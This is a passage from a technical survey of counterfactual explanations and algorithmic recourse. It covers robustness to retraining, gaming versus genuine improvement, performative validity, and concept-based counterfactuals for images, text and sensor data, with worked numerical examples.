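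BRACE also requires fully known causal equations. As a check, the researchers added random errors to the estimated effects of gender and age on the loan amount and repeated the search with λ = 1.2. The three results they report had loan amounts between $3,572 and $3,839 and nearly the same repayment period. These similar results are encouraging for small errors in the coefficients, but the test covered only one person and did not change the causal graph.

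### The case for ignoring causes

Wachter and colleagues knew in 2017 that their method treats features as independent. They defended the choice by arguing that one important use of a counterfactual explanation is to check a file for mistakes, and that a mistake in one entry usually doesn't spread to others. They added that the L1 distance suits this purpose because it matches a standard statistical model of independent errors in which most are small and a few are large.

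The loan example supports them. Suppose the applicant earns $100,000 but a clerk typed $75,000. Correcting the entry brings her total to 225,000 and she gets the loan, which matches the feature-wise explanation. Her recorded balance stays the same because it was already correct. The causal answer would mislead her here. If her true salary were $85,000, it would lead her to expect approval, but correcting the file would bring her total to only 210,000.

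They also argue that it would be extremely difficult to build an accurate causal model of how features such as age, number of pregnancies and body mass index affect one another, and even harder to explain it to the public. One of their experiments used these features, among others, to predict diabetes risk. They accept that causal counterfactuals may eventually help experts, such as doctors deciding which treatment would move a patient out of a high-risk group.

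This defence works for understanding and contesting a decision, and Karimi and colleagues agree that feature-wise explanations are useful for auditing data and testing models. It is weaker for the third aim that Wachter and colleagues set, helping people get a different decision in future. When an explanation is used as advice, treating the features as independent is a causal assumption, and Karimi and colleagues warn that it can suggest a guarantee where none exists. A lender can write to an applicant, "if our file had shown a salary of $100,000, we would have approved you", without a causal model, but to advise her to find a job at that salary, it would need to know what else the job would change.

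## Whether the advice still works after people follow it

Even if an applicant follows sound causal advice and reaches the exact profile she expected, the lender may have replaced its model by then. A binding contract of the kind Wachter and colleagues suggested would protect her. Without one, she will get the loan only if the new model also approves her.

### When the model changes for other reasons

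Lenders retrain their models when new data arrive or someone finds errors in old records. Even retraining on the same data can invalidate earlier advice, because several models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity and still study it, for example in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026).

The nearest counterfactual is especially fragile because it lies right at the decision boundary. The lender in earlier sections uses a linear model that calculates 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 1.5, and it approves scores of 0 or above. It tells an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 12 to raise her income to 39. If retraining changes the income weight from 0.1 to 0.09 and the debt weight from −0.2 to −0.21, she scores −0.51 at that income and the lender refuses her.

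Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced ROAR (RObust Algorithmic Recourse) to prepare for such changes. It looks for the x″ that minimises

max over δ in Δ of [loss(f_{w+δ}(x″), 1)] + λ · cost(x, x″)

Here w stands for the model's weights, δ is a shift in those weights, and Δ is the set of shifts the user wants to guard against. The loss is low when the shifted model approves x″. ROAR works as follows:

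1. Start from the applicant's own file.
2. Find the allowed shift in the weights that is worst for the current candidate.
3. Move the candidate a small step in the direction that lowers the loss under that shifted model plus the weighted cost.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective stops changing.

If each of the two weights can shift by up to 0.01, the case above is the worst one for this applicant. To be approved under every allowed shift, she needs an income of about 44.7, which means a raise of 14.7 instead of 9. Even the larger raise protects her only against shifts within the limit the lender chose in advance.

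The step in the third line requires gradients. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) notes that the objective must be differentiable in the candidate, so ROAR can't be used directly on decision trees. For neural networks, Upadhyay and colleagues first fit a linear approximation of the model around the applicant with LIME, a standard explanation method. *RoCourseNet* (2022) criticises the use of LIME because its approximations can be inconsistent and unfaithful to the model.

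### What robustness costs

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on three kinds of change in the data, using German credit records before and after coding errors were corrected, Californian small-business loans from different years, and student records from two Portuguese schools. For each, they trained one model on the first set of data, generated advice, and checked whether it still worked on a second model trained on the other set. They measured the size of the recommended changes by L1 distance.

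| Model | Change in data | Cost, 2017 method | Cost, ROAR | Still valid, 2017 method | Still valid, ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Corrections | 1.02 | 3.13 | 54% | 94% |
| Logistic regression | Different years | 3.57 | 3.14 | 31% | 98% |
| Logistic regression | Different school | 8.37 | 10.88 | 29% | 67% |
| Neural network | Corrections | 0.55 | 1.83 | 47% | 72% |
| Neural network | Different years | 3.78 | 4.90 | 52% | 97% |
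| Neural network | Different school | 10.09 | 21.05 | 48% | 97% |

In the second row, ROAR's advice had about double the cost of the valid advice found by the integer-programming method for linear models, which was 1.50. ROAR's robustness seems to add no cost there because the 2017 method stopped far from the nearest answer. On the corrected credit data, ROAR's advice for the neural network worked on the *original* model only 78% of the time. The linear approximation is a likely reason, since ROAR's advice for logistic regression, which needs no approximation, worked on the original model at least 99% of the time.

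Upadhyay and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the extra cost. The limit includes a term that grows with the largest distance between any two possible inputs, so it may be too loose to be much use to a particular applicant.

### Gaming and improvement

A model can also change because people follow its advice. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, describe a company that uses a model to decide whom to interview for software engineering jobs. In its past data, qualified applicants often have a master's degree in the subject or a busy record on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. So the company could advise a rejected applicant to earn the degree or to post code changes (commits) more regularly.

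The degree teaches software engineering, so it is a cause of being qualified. GitHub activity is an effect, because people who can program tend to post code. An applicant can install a tool that makes automatic commits every day, which raises her activity but teaches her nothing. This is gaming, a change that alters the prediction without altering the outcome it is meant to predict. Earning the degree is improvement, because it changes the outcome.

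If many applicants install the tool, GitHub activity no longer indicates skill. When the company retrains its model, the new model gives activity little or no weight and rejects the people who followed the advice. ROAR is poorly suited to this problem because it is designed for small shifts in the weights, and here a weight may fall to zero.

Three kinds of advice differ in the condition they have to meet:

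| Method | What it looks for | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Standard counterfactual | Cheapest new profile | The model accepts the profile |
| Causal recourse | Cheapest action | The model is likely enough to accept the resulting profile |
| Improvement-focused causal recourse (ICR) | Cheapest action | The person is likely enough to be qualified afterwards |

Causal recourse, the approach of Karimi and colleagues, is still designed only to get a favorable prediction from the model, so it will recommend automatic commits if they are the easiest way to get one. ICR never recommends them, because they don't make anyone a better programmer. But ICR requires causal knowledge about the outcome as well as the features. One version uses the full causal equations to estimate the effect on a particular person, and another uses only the causal graph to estimate average effects for similar people.

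*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022), which introduced ICR, compared it with standard counterfactuals and causal recourse. In the settings where gaming was possible and easy, the other two methods produced improvement rates close to zero, while ICR reliably led to improvement. Causal recourse also led to improvement in a setting where every feature caused the outcome. ICR's actions took more effort than those of causal recourse, so an applicant who expects the company to keep its old model has a reason to prefer the commits.

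### When advice invalidates itself

König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the retrained model also accepts everyone whom the original model would accept after they follow the advice. This must hold for the best possible retrained model, whatever share of its training data comes from people who followed the advice.

The advice still works if, once we know a person's new profile, knowing which advice she followed doesn't help us predict whether she is qualified. Advice to install a tool that makes automatic commits doesn't meet this condition, because if two applicants have equally busy GitHub records, the one who installed the tool last month is probably the weaker programmer.

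König and colleagues prove that, if there are no hidden common causes, advice can fail in only two ways. The first is that the advice changes an effect of the outcome. They give the example of patients in a closed psychiatric facility who apply to spend a day outside. The decision depends on each patient's average risk score and a quick examination of that day's mood. If refused patients learn to give different answers, the examination becomes less informative about risk. The retrained model then relies more on the average score and refuses patients with an unfavourable score however they answer.

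Advice can fail even if it changes only causes of the outcome, because the decision or the choice of advice may depend on an effect of the outcome.

König and colleagues show this with an invented group of job applicants, half of whom have a degree. Each person has a level of autonomy, spread evenly from 0 to 1, that the company cannot observe. People without a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, and people with one are qualified if it is above 0.45. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without a degree are active only if they are qualified. The company accepts any profile for which at least half the people are qualified:

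| Profile | Share of applicants | Qualified | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No degree, inactive | 27.5% | 0% | Reject |
| No degree, active | 22.5% | 100% | Accept |
| Degree, active | 50% | 55% | Accept |

The rejected applicants all have autonomy below 0.55. The company advises them to get a degree, which lowers the autonomy they need to qualify to 0.45. Only those between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified, which is 18% of them (0.10/0.55). But all the rejected applicants now have a degree and an active GitHub record, so they look the same as the original degree holders, 55% of whom are qualified.

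Suppose 20% of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice. Original applicants with this profile make up half of the other 80%, or 40% of the data. The share of people with the profile who are qualified is therefore

(0.40 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.18) / 0.60 ≈ 0.43

This is below one half, so the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree and an active record, including those who had the degree all along. König and colleagues calculate about 48% because they apply the 80:20 split directly to people with this profile, but the decision is the same. People who follow the advice need to make up only about 7% of the data for the rate to fall below one half.

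The degree did help some of these people, but the advice failed because the company had used GitHub activity to select people with low autonomy, and the degree then hid that information. The version of ICR based on individual effects would not recommend the degree if it required at least a 50% chance of success, since these applicants have only an 18% chance. The version based on averages would still recommend it, because 55% of all applicants would be qualified if everyone had a degree.

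### What restores the guarantee

Advice that changes only causes is performatively valid under either of two further assumptions. The first is that the unobserved influences on the outcome and its effects are drawn again before the person reapplies. In the psychiatric example, these influences might be the weather and the choice of examination questions, which change from day to day, so past answers contain no extra information about the patient's state on the new day.

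The other condition is that these influences stay the same and a person's profile reveals the same information about them before and after the action. This is true if each variable is a linear function of its causes plus an unobserved term, and also in some models where the unobserved term multiplies the rest. It is false for the invented job applicants, because GitHub activity reveals something about autonomy only in people without a degree.

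A company that cannot defend either assumption can leave effects out of both its decision model and its method for choosing advice. This guarantees that the advice stays valid, again if there are no hidden common causes, but may make the model much less accurate.

König and colleagues tested the three methods in five artificial settings and one based on real data about college students, where the model predicted first-year grades. Each setting had one cause and one effect. They retrained the model on data in which a third of the people had followed the advice, then compared how many people who followed the advice were accepted by the old model and by the new one.

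In the college setting, acceptance fell by nearly 80% for both standard counterfactuals and causal recourse. Acceptance did not change for ICR in any of the six settings. In one artificial setting, the version of ICR based on individual effects raised the likelihood that people with a given profile were qualified.

The researchers simulated these results with a linear causal model fitted to the student data, so no students actually followed the advice. Because that model satisfies the second assumption above, the theory already predicted that ICR would succeed there. Its success in the three artificial settings that violate the assumption is more informative. The researchers also made effects easier to change than causes, to bring out the differences between the methods. If automatic commits had taken more effort than a degree, the first two methods might have recommended the degree as well.

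### Mistakes at the decision boundary

Advice can make decisions less accurate even before anyone retrains the model. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) compare two extreme cases in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*. In the compliant case, a person whose profile changes becomes as likely to repay a loan as other people with the new profile. In the defiant case, her profile changes but her chance of repaying does not. They avoid calling the defiant case gaming, because people may follow the advice in good faith.

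Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of repaying, so refusing her is a mistake 10% of the time. The nearest counterfactual moves her to the decision boundary of the best possible model, where people have a 50% chance of repaying. The lender now approves her, which is a mistake 50% of the time if her chance of repaying rises to match (the compliant case) and 90% of the time if it stays at 10% (the defiant case).

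Fokkema and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier's error rate rises in both cases if advice moves people to its boundary. In their example, where the two classes are equally common and everyone refused follows the advice, the error rate starts at about 12%, which the paper rounds to 0.1. In the compliant case, it rises to 31%, because half the applicants move to the boundary and the lender is wrong about half of those. In the defiant case, it rises to 50%, because the lender approves everyone and half of them will not repay.

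Compliant advice can still benefit some people. In the same example, it raises the share of people who would repay from 50% to 69%. But the lender now approves everyone, and 31% of its borrowers default, up from 12%, which harms those who default as well as the lender. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how bad a default is compared with a wrongly refused loan, and the error rate gives the two equal weight.

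Advice that takes people further past the decision boundary could prevent the extra errors. Robust and plausible counterfactuals often take people further, but Fokkema and colleagues argue that they would prevent these errors only by luck, because they aren't designed to raise the chance of repayment.

The researchers also ran experiments on real datasets, assuming the compliant case. Nobody knows what would have happened to the people in the data if they had followed the advice, so a separately trained model simulated their outcomes. On census data, advice from the 2017 method raised the error rates of five neural networks from 16% to between 27% and 38%, but it lowered the error rate of a gradient-boosted tree model from 15% to 5%.

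### When the lender plans for the advice

A lender that expects people to follow its advice can adjust its threshold beforehand. Suppose refused applicants can and will raise their scores by up to 0.9. If the lender raises its threshold from 0 to 0.9, the people who can reach it are exactly those who would have been approved under the old one. Fokkema and colleagues show that in the defiant case this returns the lender's lowest achievable error rate to what it was without advice, so applicants have made an extra effort for no benefit. In the compliant case, the same people get loans, but some of them have to become better risks first, and the error rate can fall.

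Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) design the predictive model and the advice together in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*. Their method uses a causal model to calculate how each recommended action will change people's features and their true outcomes. People can game the predictive model by changing their features without improving their true outcomes, for example by opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. The method retrains the predictive model on the calculated results and repeats the process, looking for a point where retraining no longer changes the model.

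The tests used a partly artificial loan dataset and records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. Full retraining reached a stable point within a few rounds on the Taiwanese data, but it did not stabilize on the loan data when people responded strongly to the advice. Smaller updates made steadier progress. The stable models had lower prediction error than a model trained without regard to people's responses, and this advantage grew as the responses became stronger.

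The method assumes that the lender knows the causal graph and uses a linear model. With the cost function that Avasarala and colleagues chose, it recommends the same changes to every applicant. Their proof guarantees a stable point only if people's response is about a hundred-millionth of a unit response in the experiments, so the evidence that the method works under realistic conditions comes from the simulations.

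### Reapplying under different conditions

Even if the model stays the same and the applicant truly improves, other things about her may change before she reapplies. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a student who fails an exam and can resit it two weeks later. Her score is

office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

where office hours is 1 if she attended her teaching assistants' sessions and 0 if she did not. The other three vary independently around an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The pass mark is 1. She did not attend and scored 0, so her advisers tell her to attend before the resit.

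The three-step calculation from the previous section keeps all the unobserved factors fixed. It predicts that attending will raise her score to exactly 1, so she would be certain to pass. But only her ability is likely to be the same in two weeks. If her stress and sleep are drawn again at random, her expected score is still 1, but her actual score may be higher or lower. Her chance of passing is then 50%, compared with about 29% if she resits without attending.

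Plečko and colleagues call the situation stable if the fixed part of a person's circumstances stays the same and the variable part follows the same distribution as before. They prove that researchers can then estimate the effects of advice from ordinary data, without following anyone over time, although their method also assumes a particular form for the relationship between a person's first and second results. The situation is not stable if students are typically more stressed and sleep less before a resit. For example, if average stress rises by 1 and average sleep falls by 1, her chance of passing after attending is only about 14%. Estimating her chance in this case requires data on the same people before and after they act on advice.

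Fresh conditions make the result less certain for the student, but under König and colleagues' first assumption they also keep the advice from invalidating itself. That assumption requires all the relevant unobserved influences to be new. But a student's ability persists between exams, as the job applicants' autonomy did, so a first failure can still be evidence of something about her that her improved record does not show.

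## Building counterfactuals from concepts

The causal models in the last two sections used named features, such as salary and savings. A photograph consists of brightness values instead, and nobody can draw a useful causal graph of 49,152 of them. A list of the values that changed in an edited portrait explains nothing; someone has to look at the portrait and notice, say, that the cheeks are redder. Concept-based methods start with a concept, a property people have a word for, such as "smiling" in a portrait or "good service" in a restaurant review. They change that concept and check whether the model's output changes.

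A concept-based counterfactual can mention only the concepts on its list. If a classifier relies on the background of a photograph and no concept describes backgrounds, the search will return some other concept or none. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) therefore warns against choosing concepts based on expectations about what should matter, because that could hide the faults a developer most needs to find.

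### Choosing the concepts and where to change them

Labels are the most direct source of concepts. CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, has 40 yes-or-no labels for each picture, such as "young" and "wearing glasses". Labelling takes a lot of work, and yes-or-no labels are crude because they can't record degrees, such as how young someone looks.

Concepts can also come from directions inside a network. To make a prediction, a network turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. TCAV, which Kim and others introduced in 2018, trains a linear classifier to separate embeddings of images that show a concept, such as stripes, from embeddings of images that don't. The direction from the group without stripes to the group with them then represents "stripes". The method needs some example images for each concept, but not a fully labelled dataset.

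A model trained on language can supply concepts without labelled images. CLIP places pictures and captions in the same embedding space, so the embedding of a caption that mentions stripes can serve as the direction. For text, a developer can name the concept in an instruction to a large language model.

A counterfactual can change an embedding, a list of concepts, or the input itself. Changing either of the first two takes little computation, but there may be no image that would produce the changed values. Changing the input gives people a picture or text to inspect, but a second model has to generate it, and that model's biases can end up in the explanation, as they did with REVISE.

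When concepts are linked, whoever builds the counterfactual must also decide whether changing one should change the others. For example, a program that makes the person in a portrait older can keep the hair brown or let it turn grey. A change in the prediction shows the effect of ageing as a whole if the hair can turn grey, but only the effect of the other signs of age if it stays brown.

Some of these methods explain an existing model. Others require a new model with the concepts built in, and their counterfactuals explain only that new model. A hospital can't use the second kind to learn why its existing network misread a scan, even if the new model is more accurate.

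### Searching a concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first predicts named concepts from the input, and the second predicts the output from those concepts. Koh and others introduced the name in 2020. Finding a counterfactual takes four steps:

1. Run the first part to get the concepts for this input.
2. Change each concept in turn, running the second part each time.
3. If no single change gives the target output, try every pair of changes, then every set of three, and so on.
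4. Stop at the first set that works and report the concepts in it.

Suppose a model classifies restaurant reviews from three concepts, each of which is 0 or 1. The weights here are invented:

score = 3 × good food + 2 × good service + 1 × quiet − 4.5

The model outputs "positive" for any score of 0 or above. For one review, the first part finds bad food, bad service and a quiet room, so the score is 1 − 4.5 = −3.5. The search then gives these results:

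| Concepts changed | New score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Food | −0.5 | Negative |
| Service | −1.5 | Negative |
| Quiet | −4.5 | Negative |
| Food and service | 1.5 | Positive |
| Food and quiet | −1.5 | Negative |
| Service and quiet | −2.5 | Negative |

The explanation is "If the review had described good food and good service, the model would have classified it as positive." With a formula this simple, a program can skip the search and make the most helpful changes first until the score reaches 0. With a more complicated second part, the program may have to check every set.

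The same operation can correct a mistake. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user can override a wrongly predicted concept and get a new output without retraining the model. Suppose the reviewer did praise the service, but the first part of the model did not detect it. Correcting that concept raises the score only to −1.5, so this error alone did not cause the negative output. The search can't distinguish a correction from a hypothetical change, so someone has to read the review to check which one it is.

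The procedure also doesn't produce a changed review. It shows how the second part's output changes when the concepts change, but not which words would lead the first part to predict those concepts.

*Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search with a trained generator. The model converts the input into a latent code, from which it predicts the concepts and then the class. Given a different target class, the generator produces a second code, which the model converts into a new set of concepts. Training rewards the generator when the new concepts lead to the target class and penalizes it when the second code is far from the first. The trained model therefore gives a prediction and a counterfactual together.

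The researchers report accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks. They also found that training the generator and the classifier together made the classifier rely on fewer concepts and respond more strongly when someone changed one. Both effects make its explanations simpler, but they come from training the model to have simple counterfactuals. An ordinary network for the same task may use many more features.

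### Adding concepts to an embedding

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) work with an ordinary network in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*. They start from a mistake, such as a zebra that the network classifies as a dog, and look for the concepts that would correct it:

1. Learn a direction for each concept from example images, as in TCAV.
2. Split the network at one layer, so that the lower part turns an image into an embedding and the upper part turns the embedding into a prediction.
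3. Run the misclassified image through the lower part to get its embedding z.
4. Add some amount of each concept direction to z, and adjust the amounts until the upper part favours the correct class.
5. Report the concepts with the largest amounts.

If v₁, v₂, … are the concept directions and w₁, w₂, … are the amounts, step 4 minimises

loss(upper part(z + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …), correct class) + a penalty on the size of the amounts

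The penalty keeps most of the amounts at or near zero. Each amount also has upper and lower limits, so the search can't add far more of a concept than real images contain. A positive amount means the image had too little of the concept for the network to classify it correctly, and a negative amount means it had too much.

Suppose the zebra's score is 1.2 below the dog's. Each unit of "stripes" added closes the gap by 0.8, and each unit of "sofa" removed closes it by 0.3. Closing the gap takes either 1.5 units of added stripes or 4 units of removed sofa, so a search for the smallest total change adds stripes. If at most 1 unit of stripes can be added, the search must also remove about 1.3 units of sofa to close the remaining gap of 0.4, and the explanation names both concepts.

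The researchers tested the method on networks they had trained on data with a deliberate shortcut, and it accurately identified the shortcut from a single misclassified image. In two medical applications, clinicians confirmed that the explanations were useful.

This method explains the original network without changing its weights. The main uncertainty is whether the change to the embedding matches the concept it is labelled with. If most of the example images for "snow" also show skis, adding the snow direction may also add the concept of skis.

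Bjøru and colleagues illustrate the problem with TCAV, which uses the same kind of direction, in a study of a classifier that labels faces attractive or unattractive. Among women it had labelled unattractive, moving the embedding towards "arched eyebrows" raised the attractiveness score in 99.5% of cases. But when they generated portraits of young women with only the eyebrows changed, the label changed for only 3.4%. They suggest that features correlated with arched eyebrows could explain the difference. Part of the difference arises because TCAV counts any rise in the score, however small, while the second test counts only changed labels.

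### Erasing concepts in sets

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) start with a list of concepts and erase some of them from an embedding to find two kinds of minimal set. Erasing only the concepts in a contrastive set changes the prediction, so the set is a counterfactual. Keeping the concepts in an abductive set preserves the prediction even when every other concept on the list is erased, so those concepts were enough for the original output.

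For some correctly classified pictures of ships, the concept "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction. For others, erasing "bay" and "countryside" together changed the prediction. In those pictures, "countryside" had a negative strength (the embedding pointed away from that concept), so erasing the concept raised its strength to zero.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write several captions for each concept and average their CLIP embeddings to get its direction.
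2. Convert the explained network's embedding of an image into CLIP's space with a linear map learned from training images.
3. Erase a set of concepts.
4. Convert the result back with a second linear map.
5. Run the network's final layers on it and check the prediction.

Erasing one concept while keeping another is harder when their directions overlap. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, (2, 1), with "boat" pointing along (1, 0) and "harbour" along (0.6, 0.8). Measured by projection, both concepts have a strength of 2. Removing only the boat component gives (0, 1), which also cuts the strength of harbour to 0.8. The researchers' erasure method gives (0, 2.5), which reduces boat to 0 and keeps harbour at 2, but moves the embedding further from the original than removing only the boat component does.

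The other difficulty is the number of sets to check. With 150 concepts, proving that two of them are enough would require checking every combination of the other 148. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original one, so a single check with all the other concepts erased is enough. They provide some evidence for this assumption, but their sets are guaranteed to be minimal only where it holds.

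One of their three search algorithms also uses the fact that every contrastive set must share at least one concept with every abductive set. If they shared none, erasing the contrastive set would leave the abductive set intact, and the prediction would stay the same. The contrastive sets found so far therefore narrow the search for the next abductive set.

The researchers tested five image classifiers with lists of 150 to 300 concepts. A single image could have hundreds or thousands of valid sets of concepts, but in most of the groups they studied, ten or fewer sets covered all the images. Sets of one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than larger sets.

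Some of the most widely applicable sets were odd. For satellite images of annual crops, the top five included "fairy" and "coal". The classifier in that case was CLIP itself, so the cause can't be an inaccurate map between two networks. Either the classifier relies on something strange, or CLIP's direction for the caption "fairy" has little to do with fairies.

With the other classifiers, the final layers of the original network make the prediction, but from an embedding that has been converted into CLIP's space and back. For the VGG19 architecture, one of the three erasure methods often changed the prediction before erasing anything, so the researchers stopped using that method for it. They also excluded any image whose prediction changed during the conversion, so their results describe only images whose predictions it preserves.

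### Generating the changed image

*Explaining in Style* (Lang and others, 2021) introduced StylEx, an early concept-based method for images that finds its concepts without being given a list of them. The method trains a generative adversarial network to reproduce each image from a code and the classifier's output for that image. Training penalizes the generator if the classifier scores the reproduction differently from the original, so the generator has to keep even small details that affect the score.

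The program then changes the generator's internal style settings one at a time, on many images, and records how much each change moves the classifier's output. It keeps the settings with the largest effects. People look at the edited images and name what changed. For a classifier that separates cats from dogs, the named features included pupil shape and whether the mouth was open.

StylEx explains the original classifier and can find features that nobody thought to list. However, people name the features only after StylEx finds them, and a single setting may change more than one nameable thing. If one setting both opens the mouth and lengthens the snout, a viewer may notice only the mouth.

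C-VCE, the 2026 method from Oueslati and colleagues, puts a concept bottleneck in the middle of a diffusion model's denoising network. The training data are images with concept labels, and the network learns to predict both the noise and the concepts. To add a smile to a portrait, C-VCE works as follows:

1. Compress the portrait with an autoencoder and add a moderate amount of noise to the compressed version.
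2. Run the first half of the denoising network, which predicts the concepts in the noisy portrait.
3. Replace those predictions with the target concepts, in which "smiling" is 1 instead of 0, and run the second half to predict the noise. Also predict the noise with the network's own concepts.
4. Exaggerate the difference between the two noise predictions.
5. Estimate the clean image and calculate which parts of it most affect a classifier's score for the target concept. These parts form the mask.
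6. Inside the mask, remove the noise predicted in step 4. Outside it, remove whatever noise leads back to the original portrait.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until no noise is left, then decompress the result.

Step 4 calculates the noise as

(1 + w) × noise with target concepts − w × noise with own concepts

where the researchers chose w = 3. The proximity term used outside the mask is

(z_t − √α_t · x) / √(1 − α_t)

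where x is the compressed original and z_t is its current noisy version. This is the earlier formula for adding noise, solved for the noise.

Suppose one number in the compressed portrait was originally 0.5 and its noisy value is 0.7 when α_t is 0.64. The network predicts noise of 0.3 with the portrait's own concepts and 0.2 with the target concepts, which correspond to clean values of 0.65 and 0.725. Step 4 combines the two noise predictions into 4 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1, which corresponds to a clean value of 0.95. The smile now raises the clean value by 0.3 instead of 0.075, which is four times as much. The proximity term gives a noise value of (0.7 − 0.8 × 0.5)/0.6 = 0.5, and removing that much noise restores the original value of 0.5.

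The researchers first derive a version that adds the two terms everywhere, so every point is pushed toward both the smile and the original portrait. But as the noise runs out, the proximity term can dominate and bring back the unchanged portrait. With the mask, only one of the two terms applies to each part of the image, so the size of the edit depends heavily on the mask's threshold.

Changing one concept in C-VCE can still change others, because the network has learned which features occur together. When C-VCE changed women into men, it kept long hair, which some men in CelebA have, but removed make-up. Attempts to add a beard to a woman's face almost always failed. Such failures tell a developer about the training data, but not about the classifier they want to understand.

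Oueslati and colleagues present the built-in bottleneck as a replacement for an external classifier that can handle noisy images. But their diagram shows an external classifier supplying the gradients for the mask, although it works on estimated clean images. They also use an external classifier to decide whether an edit has succeeded. That classifier can affect where the portrait changes, but the diffusion model determines what a smile looks like. A successful edit therefore leaves the same doubt about the mouth and cheekbones as ACE's edits did.

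### Rewriting one concept in a text

Text editors such as MiCE look for any small edit that changes the classifier's answer. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) instead measure the effect of a chosen concept in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*. For a restaurant review, the procedure is:

1. Choose a concept and a new value, such as changing the service from bad to good.
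2. Use a causal graph to list the confounders, which are concepts that influence both the chosen concept and the classifier's output.
3. Ask a large language model to rewrite the review with the new value and to keep the confounders as they are.
4. Run the classifier on both versions and subtract the first output from the second.
5. Repeat with several rewrites and average the differences.

If the predicted probability of a positive review rises from 0.2 to 0.5, for example, the estimated effect of good service on that prediction is 0.3. A developer can use these estimates to compare concepts, and may find that service matters less than food, even when neither would change the model's answer alone.

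Step 2 is why the instruction has to mention other concepts. Suppose reviewers who praise the service usually praise the food too. A language model asked only to improve the service might also improve the food, and the measured effect would include both changes. Concepts that the service influences should not be held fixed, because that would remove part of the effect.

Rewriting every text with a large language model takes a lot of computation, so Gat and colleagues also propose matching. For each review, their method finds a real review that has the new value of the concept but is otherwise similar. It measures similarity in an embedding space trained to place a review close to rewrites that change the intended concept and far from texts that change the wrong one. The language model is needed only during training.

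In their experiments, the rewrites gave very accurate estimates of concept effects. Matching took less compute and did better than many earlier methods, and averaging over several rewrites or matches improved every method they tried. They also prove that a method must approximate counterfactuals for its explanations to be faithful by their definition.

Both approaches explain the original classifier using only its outputs, so they also work on large language models. The language model that writes the edits gets no feedback from the classifier, so it can't search for odd phrases that happen to flip the prediction. But this also means the method will miss a shortcut such as the "7/10" at the end of a film review unless someone lists ratings as a concept.

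### Concepts in sensor readings

The readings from a motion sensor contain neither objects nor words. Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptCF*, get their concepts from a formula. One version splits a recording into six parts:

reading = trend × time + bias + scale × (slow pattern + variability × fast pattern)

Bias is the average level, and scale is the size of the movements around it. A program can change one part and then use the formula to rebuild the recording. If the bias is 2, the scale is 3 and the expression in brackets is 0.5 at some moment, the reading there is 3.5 (ignoring the trend). Lowering the scale to 1 changes that reading to 2.5 and also moves every other reading towards the average level.

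ConceptCF searches with a genetic algorithm. The first generation consists of the training recording most similar to the original among those with a different class, plus altered copies of that recording. In later generations, ConceptCF randomly changes numbers such as the scale within the observed range. It replaces each pattern as a whole with a similar one from the training data, because random changes to single points could turn a slow pattern into a fast one. The score rewards confidence, closeness, few changed concepts and plausibility, and heavily penalizes a recording that keeps its original class. The best candidates always survive, so the final answer is valid and scores at least as well as the real recording that started the search.

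A classifier labelled one recording "walk". The counterfactual, which it labelled "sit", had a smaller scale and a different bias. A second version of ConceptCF, which splits recordings into frequency bands, changed the low frequencies instead. Both are valid explanations of the original classifier's prediction, so the choice of formula affects what the user learns.

Across five datasets, the six-part version changed between one and two concepts on average. Jutte and colleagues rank it first for sparsity, but they count changed concepts for their own method and changed points or stretches of the recording for the others. A change of scale counts as one change, although it alters nearly every reading. The 2017 search stayed closer to the original on four of the five datasets. Jutte and colleagues did not test whether people understand the explanations.

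### Letting linked concepts move

The framework from Bjøru and colleagues uses two models in addition to the classifier it explains. A causal model describes how the concepts influence one another, and a generator turns a set of concepts into an input while holding fixed everything the concepts don't cover. To explain a prediction, the framework changes a concept in the causal model, works out how the linked concepts would change, generates an image for each possible outcome and runs the original classifier on it. The result is the probability that changing the concept would have been enough to alter the prediction.

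They demonstrated this on a classifier that labels CelebA portraits young or old. In their causal model, being old makes grey hair and glasses more likely. When they made one young woman old but left her without grey hair or glasses, the classifier still labelled her young. It labelled her old when they also gave her grey hair, glasses or both. The effect of making her old on the label therefore depends on how likely she would then be to have at least one of them.

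The causal model sorts people into types according to when they go grey:

| Type | Share |
|---|---|
| Never grey | 77.4% |
| Grey when old, men only | 15.1% |
| Grey when old, men and women | 7.1% |
| Women grey when old, men always | 0.3% |
| Always grey | 0.1% |

The woman is young and not grey, which rules out only the last type. She would go grey with age if she belonged to the third or fourth type, so the probability that she would go grey is 7.4/99.9, or about 7.4%. This calculation follows the three steps from the salary example, with a person's type as the unobserved factor. For a young man without grey hair, it gives about 22%. For the woman, adding the chance that she would wear glasses but not have grey hair gives a 12.1% probability of grey hair, glasses or both.

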